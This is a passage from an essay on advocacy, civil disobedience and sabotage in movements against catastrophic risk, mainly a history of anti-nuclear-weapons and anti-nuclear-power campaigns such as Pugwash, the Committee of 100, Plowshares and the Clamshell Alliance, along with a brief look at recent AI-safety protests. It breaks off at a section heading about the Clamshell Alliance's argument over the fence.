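# Advocacy, civil disobedience and sabotage in four movements against catastrophic risk: nuclear, climate, biosecurity and AI

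## What separates advocacy, civil disobedience and sabotage?

Movements against catastrophic risk try to stop or make safer human activities that their members believe could kill enormous numbers of people or, in the worst case, end civilisation. Four of them are the campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, the climate movement, the field of biosecurity (the prevention of disastrous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate) and the groups that fear advanced artificial intelligence. Most of what their members do is lawful, such as writing papers, briefing officials and demonstrating. A minority trespass or block roads, and a much smaller number have damaged property.

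Outsiders sometimes find this restraint puzzling. In 2007 the writer John Lanchester called it "strange and striking" that climate activists had committed no terrorism, and an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the near absence of violence as even stranger by then. The journalist Brandon Pho, in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), noticed a similar gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

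Advocacy means trying to persuade by lawful means, such as research, lobbying, petitions, lawsuits and permitted protest. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent and deliberate lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy, usually by people who accept arrest. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property to stop an activity or raise its cost. Direct action means obstructing the opposed activity itself instead of asking someone else to stop it. It can be lawful or unlawful, so a blockade can be both direct action and civil disobedience.

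### A ladder of tactics

The tactics fall into rough levels, from ordinary politics at the bottom to bloodshed at the top. The examples for the top three levels come from the Carnegie Endowment's article.

1. Lobbying. A voter asks her member of parliament to support a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems.
2. Permitted march. On 5 December 2026 hundreds of people walked through central London to Downing Street to demand state controls on AI. The police monitored the procession and had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
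3. Hunger strike. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on his tenth day without food outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. He wants the company to give up recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, as Davis reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026).
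4. Blockade. In 2022 hundreds of activists sat down in front of the wheels of private jets at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam so that the planes could not take off.
5. Damage to property. In 2016 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya damaged six machines at work on the Dakota Access oil pipeline in Iowa.
6. Violence against people. In 1977 the Red Army Faction, a West German far-left group, kidnapped the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer. This example comes from outside the climate movement, where attacks on people are very rare.

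The order reflects distance from ordinary politics, and it matches legality and harm only loosely. A hunger strike is more drastic than a march but usually breaks no law. A lawful march becomes unlawful if the police order the crowd to disperse and it stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* repeats the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers may hurt more people than minor vandalism does. Some acts also fit no category well. When two members of the British group Just Stop Oil threw soup at a Van Gogh painting in 2022, they were seeking attention, not obstructing an oil company. The Carnegie Endowment leaves such acts out of its study of obstruction and sabotage for that reason.

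### Rawls and King

Most later writers on civil disobedience start from the American philosopher John Rawls, even when they disagree with him. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls defined it as a breach of law that is public, nonviolent, conscientious and political, and that usually aims to change a law or a government policy. By "public" he meant that people act openly and give fair notice. By "political" he meant that they appeal to principles of justice their fellow citizens already share, rather than to religious doctrine or their own interests. He thought violence would ruin this appeal, and that people engaged in civil disobedience may warn the majority but not threaten it.

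People who commit civil disobedience may break a law other than the one they object to. Opponents of a foreign policy cannot disobey it directly, so they may trespass or break traffic laws instead. Nearly all lawbreaking over catastrophic risk is indirect in this way, because no law requires ordinary citizens to build warheads or train AI models.

Rawls placed civil disobedience at the outer edge of "fidelity to law." His protester lives in a nearly just democracy and accepts its constitution. She breaks a law publicly and takes the punishment, which gives the majority some reason to believe she is sincere. Rawls distinguished her from the militant, who has given up on the majority's sense of justice and may therefore try to escape the penalty. He thought militancy was surely justified in some circumstances.

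He also wanted citizens to reserve civil disobedience for clear and serious injustice, above all the denial of equal basic liberties, and to try the normal appeals first. He was wary of it in disputes over economic policy, where the answer depends on speculative theory and extensive statistics. Campaigns against catastrophic risk don't fit this scheme well, because they usually object to a probability. That probability is often contested, and the public can't observe it as it can observe officials turning a voter away from the polls.

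Martin Luther King had already made acceptance of the penalty a condition in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), writing that whoever breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to ...". King was urging Americans to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools while breaking segregation laws himself, so he needed to explain how he differed from segregationists who evaded or defied the law. He answered that someone who willingly goes to jail to rouse the conscience of the community shows the highest respect for law. His organisation prepared volunteers with workshops that asked whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back.

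King was less gentle about pressure than that sentence suggests. He planned the Birmingham campaign for the Easter shopping season so that a boycott would hurt the merchants, and he said plainly that he wanted a crisis severe enough to force the city to negotiate. (He called all of this "direct action", marches included, which is a looser use of the term than obstruction alone.)

On one reading, accepting the penalty requires only that people submit to arrest and prosecution. They can still plead not guilty and contest the charge, for instance with a necessity defence, the claim that breaking the law was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm.

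### Delmas and "uncivil" disobedience

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks this tradition rules out too much. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she uses "principled disobedience" for any illegal act of resistance that has a moral or political motive. Some of it is civil, meaning public, nonviolent, non-evasive and broadly respectful. She calls an act uncivil if it is covert, evades the police, uses force or is deliberately offensive. She argues that uncivil acts can be permissible, and sometimes obligatory, even in a legitimate democracy. As a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes, Americans who hid runaway slaves acted covertly and evaded the law. They could hardly have helped them otherwise.

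Philosophers have based a duty to obey the law on justice, fairness to others who obey, the duty to help people in peril, and membership of a political community. Delmas argues that under unjust conditions each of these can also support a duty to resist. A critic reviewing her book *A Duty to Resist* for Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books objects that she never makes the connection between the two sets of duties clear. According to Northeastern University, where she teaches, she does not think principle alone justifies breaking the law.

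Critics usually reply to Delmas that uncivil tactics backfire. In *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society* (2021), she answers that the evidence for this comes from studies of violence, while an act may be uncivil merely because it is secret. The public did not turn against "Deep Throat", the anonymous source in the Watergate scandal, for concealing his name. She adds that persuasion may not be the aim, since activists who attack whaling ships are trying to save whales, whether or not onlookers approve. She also suspects that the backlash is self-fulfilling, because people shun uncivil protest when they expect everyone else to shun it. Finally, she notes that some studies of the radical flank effect find that a movement's more extreme wing raises support for its moderates, while others find that it lowers support.

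The point about secrecy seems right, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk than for her own cases. The informant exposed a crime that had already happened. The people who hid slaves, like those who now shelter migrants, gave immediate help to someone they could name. A person who secretly disables a machine to avert a disaster decades away cannot name anyone they have helped, and will have helped no one if the forecast is wrong.

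### Three disputed borders

Whether property damage counts as violence matters because the public is quicker to turn against a protest labelled "violent", and the police are quicker to use force. Officials, much of the public and many scholars say it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to the ideas that property is an extension of its owner and that people who smash things are likely to go on to hurt someone. King came to reject the view, saying after the riots of 1967 that a life is sacred, whereas property exists to serve life and "has no personal being". The political scientist William Scheuerman, who recalls the speech in Public Seminar, uses it to argue that we should ask whether the damaged thing supports anyone's life. A family restaurant that burned down during the Minneapolis protests of 2020 did, but in his view the missile parts that Daniel Berrigan and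 other Plowshares peace activists damaged at a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania in 1980 did not.

The test is attractive but harder to apply to a pipeline or a power station, which helps heat people's homes but also contributes to climate change. Other theorists, including Delmas, treat property damage as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent, and judge it case by case. Still others count it as nonviolent if it is minor and plainly tied to the message. But most scholars and the media still call such acts violent, according to Penn Press, which published Scheuerman's book on the subject. American climate activists have mostly followed the stricter view. *Where Should the Climate Movement Go Next?*, a review in The Nation, describes a commitment to nonviolence broad enough to exclude all property damage.

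Theorists also disagree about secrecy. Rawls required fair notice, but anti-nuclear activists who announce that they will walk onto a military base will find the gate shut and the police waiting. Many theorists have therefore dropped the demand for advance warning. Some also accept secrecy during the act if the person owns up afterwards. That definition includes Edward Snowden, who covertly copied classified files on American surveillance and then gave his name. Delmas would call a covert act uncivil and ask separately whether it was justified. The disagreement is partly about what "civil" means, but it becomes substantive when activists never intend to own up or see no merit in arrest. An advocate of greater militancy in The Nation's *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* urges the climate movement to stop treating arrest as a moral and strategic virtue, whereas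 Rawls and King relied on willingness to be arrested as proof of good faith.

Some philosophers hold that civil disobedience may persuade people but not coerce them, meaning interfere with their choices so that they do what they otherwise would not. The Schiphol sit-in fails that standard because it stopped the jets from leaving, whether or not their owners were persuaded. King thought the contrast between persuasion and coercion was false, and wrote of "nonviolent coercion", which forces an opponent to negotiate and may also stir consciences. Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive, and distinguished them from fasts meant to exert moral pressure.

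Motive does not settle the question either, because people in the same blockade may have different motives. Scheuerman, in *Political disobedience and the climate emergency* (2022), finds two diverging approaches among climate activists whose illegal acts can look equivalent from outside. Who bears the burden is perhaps a better guide. A roadblock burdens commuters who have little say over energy policy, whereas an act aimed at an oil company burdens the firm. Lai and Lim, in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* (2023), conclude on this ground that some uncivil acts are fairer than civil ones, contrary to the usual assumption that civil tactics are more defensible.

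### The four communities

The anti-nuclear movement contains two campaigns with overlapping members. Opponents of nuclear weapons include scientists, clergy, pacifists and peace-camp residents. They fear a war that could destroy whole societies, and they appeal to governments and voters. Many opponents of nuclear power live near a plant or a proposed site. They fear accidents and radioactive waste, and they take their case to regulators, courts and electricity companies as well as politicians.

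Climate activists include large organisations such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, landowners in a pipeline's path, Black and Latino neighbourhoods fighting pollution, and Pacific islanders who have confronted coal ships in canoes. They fear deadlier heat, extreme weather and rising seas. They try to influence governments, fossil fuel companies and the firms that insure or finance them. The Carnegie Endowment points out that their task is unusually diffuse, because people everywhere rely on fossil fuels in daily life and no small group of decision-makers could end their use.

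Biosecurity is closer to a profession than a protest movement. Its members are mostly microbiologists, public health officials, security analysts and researchers at universities and policy institutes. They worry about natural pandemics, pathogens escaping from laboratories and someone building a biological weapon. They often want to influence their own colleagues: scientists, funders, journal editors, companies that make DNA to order, and the officials who regulate them.

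The AI risk community includes technical researchers, policy institutes and street campaigners such as PauseAI, which drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026. They mainly fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which at worst could lead to human extinction. They press AI companies, those companies' staff and legislators. Protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in October wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and new rules from Congress, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The community now overlaps with other movements. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for that month's national protest, lists a nurses' union and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, among its partners. Extinction Rebellion, another climate group, helped to organise the London march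 in December, where many complaints were about data centres' energy use.

Each of the four movements is a loose set of groups with no central authority or formal membership, so anyone can act in its name and no one can be expelled from the movement as a whole. This leaves only limited ways to police it. A group can adopt a nonviolence code (written rules that participants in its actions must accept, usually or face removal), expel a member or publicly disown an act, and a donor can withhold money. These powers work best on people who want to stay in good standing, and even then imperfectly. Ende Gelände, a German group that occupies coal mines, had an "action consensus" under which every participant pledged not to damage machines or infrastructure, according to the writer Andreas Malm, quoted in the Sydney Review of Books. In 2022 the group took part in an action at a gas terminal in Wilhelmshaven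 and admitted to damaging machinery and pipes there.

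## How far did campaigners against nuclear weapons think they could go?

Opponents of nuclear weapons had tried most of these tactics within forty years of Hiroshima, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell tried several of them. He was the main author of the manifesto that led scientists from both sides of the Cold War to start meeting in private. He then became president of Britain's largest lawful campaign against the bomb, but resigned at 88 to organise mass lawbreaking. Campaigners disagreed first about whether to break the law, and later about whether it was acceptable to do so secretly or to damage weapons.

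### The scientists

Some of the earliest campaigners had worked on the atomic bomb. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime weapons programme, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945 to explain the new weapons to politicians and the public. The hydrogen bomb made their work more urgent. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was far larger than planned and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One of them died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto asking scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and later conferences kept its name.

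The Pugwash scientists' methods were very different from street protest. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how a small committee invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The scientists argued in private, then published a statement of their main findings. Many officials at first thought the group politically unreliable, but over the 1960s and 1970s they came to value it as a rare channel between East and West for trying out ideas before governments took them up formally. Heads of state sent messages of support to the annual conference.

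Pugwash had to look neutral to keep this access. Cyrus Eaton, the steel magnate who paid for the first conference, was openly friendly towards the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960 Eaton told the press that the next meeting would be in Moscow because the State Department wouldn't admit Chinese physicists. According to Sachse, the angriest response came from the three American members of the Pugwash committee, not from Washington. Eaton had broken no law, but his publicity had made him a liability, so the group gave up his money and struggled to replace it. Its American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000, and in most years it had about half that.

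The achievement historians most often link to Pugwash is the 1963 treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Rubinson (2019) surveyed the research in *Pugwash literature review report*. A summary by the review's funder, *History of philanthropy literature review pugwash*, cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave the conferences direct credit. The Nobel Prize website's page on the *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits them only with "useful background roles". This more modest claim seems safer, because both governments had other reasons to want a treaty by 1963. Fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

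### Britain's quarrel over sitting down

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in February 1958, with Russell as president and John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral, as chairman. It wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, and its leaders hoped to convert the Labour Party and, through it, a future government. Its best-known event was the Easter march between London and the weapons research centre at Aldermaston. A few members of CND's executive also supported the Direct Action Committee, a small pacifist group that had obstructed work at a missile base. CND cautiously accepted direct action as a possible method in 1958, but Collins and most of the leadership opposed any unlawful protest.

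Their strategy seemed to be working in October 1960, when Labour's annual conference voted for unilateral disarmament against the wishes of the party's leader. But Russell resigned from CND that month and launched the Committee of 100 to organise mass civil disobedience. He and Collins disliked each other, but he also had tactical reasons. In the New Statesman the following February, he argued that the press was tiring of lawful marches, so campaigners needed to do things that newspapers were certain to report. He also thought people wrongly believed themselves powerless, and that they could force the government to give way if everyone who disapproved of its policy joined in mass disobedience.

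These reasons call for different campaigns. A few thousand people can get into the newspapers, but overwhelming the police and the prisons takes far more. The Committee never settled which it was attempting. Russell mainly wanted publicity. The pacifists who came over from the Direct Action Committee followed Gandhi and hoped to build a nonviolent society, while the anarchists wanted something closer to an insurrection. They argued about whether nonviolence was a principle or just a tactic. Carroll (2023) notes in *'Fill the jails'* that the Committee and CND shared some members but always remained separate.

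The Committee expected strict discipline, at least in the street. It asked demonstrators to keep quiet, shout no slogans and stay away if they couldn't accept nonviolence, and it advised them to go limp if the police arrested them. It would not hold a sit-down until at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. According to MayDay Rooms' *Committee of 100*, the founders hoped that a list of a hundred members would discourage the police from picking out individuals.

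For most of 1961 this worked. The first sit-down, outside the Ministry of Defence in February, produced no arrests, which surprised the organisers. In April the police arrested 826 people in Parliament Square. Before the next big demonstration, in September, a court ordered the Committee's members to promise good behaviour for a year. Thirty-two refused and went to prison, including Russell, who was 89. The publicity helped bring perhaps 12,000 to 15,000 people to Trafalgar Square, where the police made 1,314 arrests.

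The Committee then tried to move from symbolic protest to obstructing the weapons. It planned demonstrations on 9 December at several air bases, chiefly Wethersfield in Essex, where American squadrons were on constant alert. A trained group was to walk in and keep the aircraft on the ground for about six hours. The organisers announced this in advance, in line with Rawls's view that civil disobedience should be public. About 3,000 police and servicemen were waiting at Wethersfield, and nobody got in. Some 5,000 people demonstrated there and elsewhere, many fewer than in September.

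Before the protest, detectives had arrested six of the younger organisers, whom prosecutors charged with conspiracy under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act. Russell said he was equally responsible, but the authorities declined to arrest him. Five of the six got eighteen months in prison and the sixth, Helen Allegranza, got twelve. The Labour MP Sydney Silverman asked why the government had used a section headed "penalties for spying" when the Attorney-General had told the court that no one was alleging spying (Hansard, 1962). The next day, he pointed out that people who sat in the road faced a maximum fine of forty shillings (Hansard, *Official secrets acts prosecutions*, 1962).

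The six appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which upheld their convictions in *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962). Lord Reid described the plan as "a kind of temporary sabotage", although the six had meant to obstruct the aircraft, not damage them. The trial judge had refused to let their lawyers call evidence that grounding nuclear bombers was good for the country, and Lord Reid agreed with him. He said that anyone could urge the government to change its defence policy, but no one could challenge that policy in court, where a juror's opinion on it would be worth no more than anyone else's. Lord Radcliffe added that the hope of disarmament was only the defendants' motive, and that their purpose was to stop the aircraft, which made them saboteurs under the Act.

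The government countered both the hundred names and the plan to fill the jails by imprisoning a few organisers and fining nearly everyone else. Some of the leaders were less willing to go to jail than they had expected. They appealed strenuously, and one of the six, Pat Pottle, went on the run. In an internal memorandum, the Committee was criticised for having become "a public spectacle", isolated from public opinion. The art critic Herbert Read resigned, calling the December action "strategically foolish". By the end of 1962 half of the original hundred had left, and the Committee had cancelled a sit-down for lack of volunteers.

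### The Spies for Peace

Some members had learned from Wethersfield that announcing a plan could get its organisers imprisoned. On 16 February 1963 four of them drove from London to look for a secret government site near Reading. *Danger! Official Secret* (Carroll, 2010) describes how they got into Regional Seat of Government 6, one of a network of bunkers from which officials would have ruled what was left of Britain after a nuclear attack. On a second visit they copied documents. The group, which called itself the Spies for Peace, sent about 4,000 copies of an anonymous pamphlet to newspapers, politicians and activists. The pamphlet reached the Aldermaston march that Easter, and hundreds of marchers left the route to protest at the bunker, against the wishes of CND's leaders.

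The police never caught any of the Spies for Peace. Four told their story to Carroll nearly half a century later, and History Workshop's *Spies for Peace* introduces another, Nic Ralph, who came forward on the sixtieth anniversary. The group failed Rawls's and King's basic test of civil disobedience, because its members hid and escaped the penalty. Like Gandhi, many of the Committee's pacifists also considered openness part of nonviolence. The anarchists instead concluded that a small underground group could inform the public and stay out of prison.

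Anonymity was less of a problem for a leak than for a sit-down, because readers of the pamphlet could judge the documents without knowing who had copied them.

### SANE and the Committee for Non-Violent Action

American campaigners divided the work in a similar way, but with less bitterness, because they planned the division from the start. Pacifists and liberals who met in 1957 set up two organisations. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) kept to newspaper advertisements, petitions and rallies. The Committee for Non-Violent Action took on the lawbreaking. Its members trespassed at the Nevada test site, and in 1958 four of them tried to sail a small boat, the Golden Rule, into the Pacific testing zone. They announced the voyage beforehand, and a court in Honolulu jailed them for sixty days.

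SANE's worst split was over who could be a member. In 1960 a senator accused it of harbouring communists, and its leaders responded by barring communists from membership, which drove out some supporters. Like Pugwash, SANE was protecting its access to government. Its co-founder Norman Cousins went on to carry messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev before the test ban.

### Plowshares and the destruction of property

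The sit-downs and voyages involved no property damage. That changed with a group of Catholic radicals who had first opposed the Vietnam War. In 1968 the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan and seven others destroyed military draft files at Catonsville, Maryland, and waited for the police. Their circle argued that some property has no right to exist, and gave gas chambers and nuclear weapons as examples.

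Other Catholic pacifists had doubts. The monk Thomas Merton thought the Catonsville raid bordered on violence, partly because the raiders had pushed past frightened clerks. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement, admired their courage but was uneasy about destroying property and didn't want it to become the movement's method. Merton and Day were worried about how the people nearby would experience the act and what it would teach other activists, so their objections apply even if draft files and warheads have no value.

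In the 1980 raid on the General Electric plant, the Berrigans and six others damaged two nose cones made for nuclear warheads, poured blood on documents and prayed until the police came. They took the name Plowshares from the prophet Isaiah, who foretold that nations would beat their swords into ploughshares. They called the raid disarmament and said it was nonviolent because they had hurt no one and the nose cones existed only to kill. Opponents of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire had just split over a much smaller act, cutting a fence. The Plowshares group planned in secret but stayed to take responsibility, which puts it somewhere between the Committee of 100 and the Spies for Peace.

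Courts have had to decide whether breaking into a nuclear weapons site and damaging it is sabotage. On 28 July 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, got through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the government stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans, splashed blood and chipped the corner of the storage building. When a guard arrived, they offered him bread. They did about $8,000 of damage, and the government closed the site for 15 days to find out how they had got so far.

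Prosecutors first charged the three with trespass and damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespass charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to twenty years in prison. A jury convicted them. The judge sentenced Rice to 35 months in prison and the two men to 62 months each, and ordered them to pay $52,953, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Convicted Of Sabotage At The Y-12 National Security Complex Sentenced* (2014).

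In *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. It held that interfering with the national defence means impairing the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself. Disabling a fighter jet on alert in Alaska would meet that test, but disabling one in a museum would not. Y-12 housed no weapons, and the government had not tried to show that its brief closure affected the arsenal. The judges distinguished the case from an earlier one in which Carl Kabat, one of the 1980 group, damaged a missile silo while trying to disable the missile inside. In September 2015 a judge resentenced the three to time already served, as Loller (2015) reported in *Nun who vandalized uranium bunker resentenced to time served*.

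Like Lord Radcliffe, the American judges separated what the defendants immediately meant to do from their hopes of disarmament. The results differed because the Wethersfield six meant to ground aircraft, though they planned no damage, while the Y-12 three damaged a building but impeded no weapon. A supporter quoted by Nukewatch welcomed the ruling because the three were "not saboteurs". But the victory was awkward, since Rice had said she went to "begin the work of disarmament" and won her appeal because the court found that the break-in had "zero effect" on the nation's ability to fight.

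Prosecutors did not use the Sabotage Act in the next major case. On 4 April 2018, fifty years after King's assassination, seven Plowshares activists entered the Kings Bay base in Georgia, home port for submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles. One of the seven was Martha Hennessy, Dorothy Day's granddaughter. Some defaced a display of decommissioned missiles, and others unfurled banners near the bunkers that hold live weapons. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy, trespass and two counts of damaging property.

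The defendants argued that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act protected them, because their faith required them to act against nuclear weapons. The government accepted on appeal that their beliefs were sincere, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Grady* (2021). According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the defendants had suggested that the navy could have given them a place on the base for "symbolic disarmament". The judges replied that the practice on trial was breaking in and destroying property, not a permitted ceremony. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022. In Scotland, by contrast, a court in Greenock had acquitted three women who damaged Trident equipment in 1999.

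The sentences were well below the twenty-year maximum. Peace News' *Kings Bay sentences* lists six of the seven: Hennessy received 10 months, Clare Grady a year and a day, Carmen Trotta and Patrick O'Neill 14 months each, Elizabeth McAlister the 17 months she had already served, and the priest Stephen Kelly 33 months. Kelly had already spent more than eight years in prison for similar acts, so those punishments had not deterred him. By then some pacifists outside the Catholic tradition firmly supported the group. In *War Resisters League Commends Kings Bay Plowshares*, Barfield (2020) thanked the seven on behalf of one of America's oldest secular pacifist organisations.

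### What the campaigns changed

Historians give the scientists the most specific credit. Kraft and colleagues cite the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who traced Pugwash's part in preparing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash for many years, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. The historian Lawrence Wittner thinks the antinuclear movement as a whole heavily influenced Gorbachev. Others say the 1987 treaty came about because NATO stood firm and deployed its own missiles.

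It is harder to find a policy that the lawbreakers changed. The sociologist Martin Shaw argues that the Committee of 100 drove the mass movement in Britain from 1961 to 1963, and its protests did get press coverage. But public support for unilateral disarmament fell while the Committee was most active, Labour reversed its vote for unilateral disarmament in 1961, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that the sit-downs did harm, because Labour's leader was campaigning hard against unilateralism in the same months, and nobody can say how CND would have fared without the Committee.

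The evidence that Pugwash influenced policy also has weaknesses. Its members met in private, many of the relevant government records remain classified, and much of the praise comes from people who took part. It is therefore hard to tell whether its scientists persuaded ministers or were useful to ministers who already favoured the same policies.

Lawful advocates achieved the clearest recent success. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of advocacy groups, worked with sympathetic governments towards a treaty banning the weapons, and 122 states voted for it in July 2017. The campaign won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Its influence on the treaty is easier to trace than Pugwash's on the test ban, because much of the work was public. Its influence on nuclear arsenals is harder to show, since no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Researchers have studied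 the campaign for this treaty more closely than most recent campaigns, but the Wilson Center still describes understanding of civil society's effect on nuclear policy as "limited".

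## Why did campaigners against nuclear power split over cutting fences?

Opponents of nuclear power had an easier target than opponents of nuclear weapons. Warheads are kept behind armed guards, but a power station starts as a building site, often beside a town whose residents don't want it, and delays cost its owners money. Campaigners could hope to stop a plant by obstructing construction, even if they never persuaded a minister. By the late 1970s many of them agreed on obstruction but disagreed about what property they could damage to achieve it.

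### Sam Lovejoy's tower

On 22 February 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a 27-year-old who lived on a communal farm, toppled a 500-foot weather tower that a utility had put up in Montague, Massachusetts, to gather data for two proposed reactors. He then flagged down the first car he saw, a police cruiser, and asked for a lift to the station, according to Common Dreams (2013). There he handed over a typed statement explaining why he had done it, in which he wrote that "positive action is the only option left open to us."

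Lovejoy faced a felony charge that September. The historian Howard Zinn testified on his behalf, and the trial became a debate about nuclear power. The court acquitted him on a technicality, though Common Dreams reports that a poll of the jurors showed they would have acquitted him anyway.

Toppling the tower was sabotage, but Lovejoy then gave his name and submitted to arrest, as Rawls and King asked of people who commit civil disobedience. The Plowshares activists would do the same in 1980. Journalists have tended to judge Lovejoy by what he did after the toppling. In *50 years ago, one-man's action helped spark the anti-nuke movement*, Kalish (2024) calls the toppling civil disobedience and credits it with helping to start a national movement. The utility postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1976 and cancelled it in 1980, after spending $29 million. A weather tower is a trivial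 part of a project that size, so if Lovejoy helped to stop the plant, he did it through publicity.

### How the Clamshell Alliance worked

Some of the Montague activists next turned to Seabrook, a small town on the New Hampshire coast where Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to build two reactors. Seabrook and several neighbouring towns had voted against the plant, but federal regulators approved it in June 1976. The following month, the plant's opponents founded the Clamshell Alliance, a federation of local groups from across New England. They planned to occupy the site.

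Although some of its founders came from Lovejoy's circle, the Alliance did not allow property damage. Its rules for the 1977 occupation, several of which appear in Fifth Estate's *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), also banned running, moving after dark and breaking through police lines. Everyone was to sit down if a confrontation started, and nobody could change the rules during the action.

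All occupiers also had to attend a five-to-seven-hour nonviolence session, where they role-played confrontations as both police and protesters. They then joined an affinity group, a small team whose members looked after one another on the site and in jail. According to *Summer at Seabrook* (Bove, 1978), groups for the occupation planned for 1978 were to have 15 to 20 people each.

The Clamshell Alliance made decisions by consensus, which two staff members of a Quaker peace organisation had suggested. *The Theology of Consensus* (Kauffman, 2015) traces the method to Quaker worship, where members talk and wait in the belief that patience will reveal God's will. The Alliance adopted the procedure without the theology. Each local group discussed a proposal and sent a "spoke" to a monthly Coordinating Committee, and the most important questions went to a congress of the whole Alliance. People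 with mild doubts could stand aside, but one person with a serious objection of principle could block the proposal. A decision by the whole Alliance took at least two months.

Rudy Perkins, the militant who wrote the Fifth Estate article, complained that trainees practised handing over a "provocateur", such as someone cutting a fence, to the police. When his own affinity group proposed to come without training, organisers applied these rules and refused it legal support, tactical information and any say in decisions. Harvey Wasserman, a Clamshell spokesman, later confirmed to a member of the newspaper's staff that the Alliance had excluded groups and cooperated with the police. The Committee of 100, by contrast, had only asked people who couldn't accept nonviolence to stay away.

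### The armories

Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation, on 1 August 1976, and 180 at the second, three weeks later. Members joked about "Clam magic" and resolved to bring ten times as many people each time. On 30 April 1977 about 1,800 people walked onto the site. The Alliance had given its general plans to the police, who did not try to keep the occupiers out. Perkins says that lawyers for the two sides had agreed to narrow a court injunction to the fenced core of the site.

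The occupiers pitched tents, dug latrines and held meetings. Arrests began the next day and reached 1,414. The state locked the protesters in National Guard armories, where many refused bail and kept protesting. They held workshops and talent shows and talked at length with their guards. After two weeks the governor, Meldrim Thomson, gave in and released the last 500 or so without bail. In *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, an ethnographic study of the Alliance, Downey (1986) counts about three dozen similar groups that formed around the country within a year.

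Construction continued, however. Some members later argued that the protest had succeeded as publicity only because the authorities had made the mistakes of letting the occupiers in and then setting high bail. These members did not expect the authorities to repeat either mistake.

### The legal rally of 1978

The Alliance hoped to bring 18,000 trained occupiers to Seabrook in June 1978, but by May it had trained just over 5,000. The company had meanwhile put tall fences around the site, and the committee organising the occupation suggested letting any group breach them if it wanted to. Other members objected to mixing such different tactics in one action.

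While the campaigners were arguing, New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered them the site for a legal rally if they agreed to leave afterwards. The Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*, a history on the group's website, says members later learned that he had timed the offer to exploit their divisions and slow decision-making.

The Coordinating Committee consulted local groups and at first turned him down. But the press was warning of an invasion by violent outsiders, and all but one of the nearby landowners who had offered the occupiers their fields withdrew their offers. In the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a committee member who lived in the area recalls that she was among those who told an emergency meeting they couldn't support an occupation their neighbours didn't want. The committee reluctantly agreed by consensus to accept the rally, without consulting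 the local groups again.

Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came, including many local residents who would never have joined an illegal protest, and everyone left on time. But members who had spent months preparing to be arrested felt betrayed. They accused the committee of elitism, and some hinted that police agents were involved. Dissidents formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy.

The committee member who wrote the recollection concedes that the decision was undemocratic but still thinks it was necessary. The Alliance had promised in its founding statement to occupy the site and to defend the right of communities to decide their own future, and in June 1978 it couldn't do both. Her argument seems strong for a group that depended on its neighbours' land and goodwill. As she recognises, it would be weaker as a general rule, because fear also led many Southerners to oppose civil rights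 demonstrations.

### The argument over the fence

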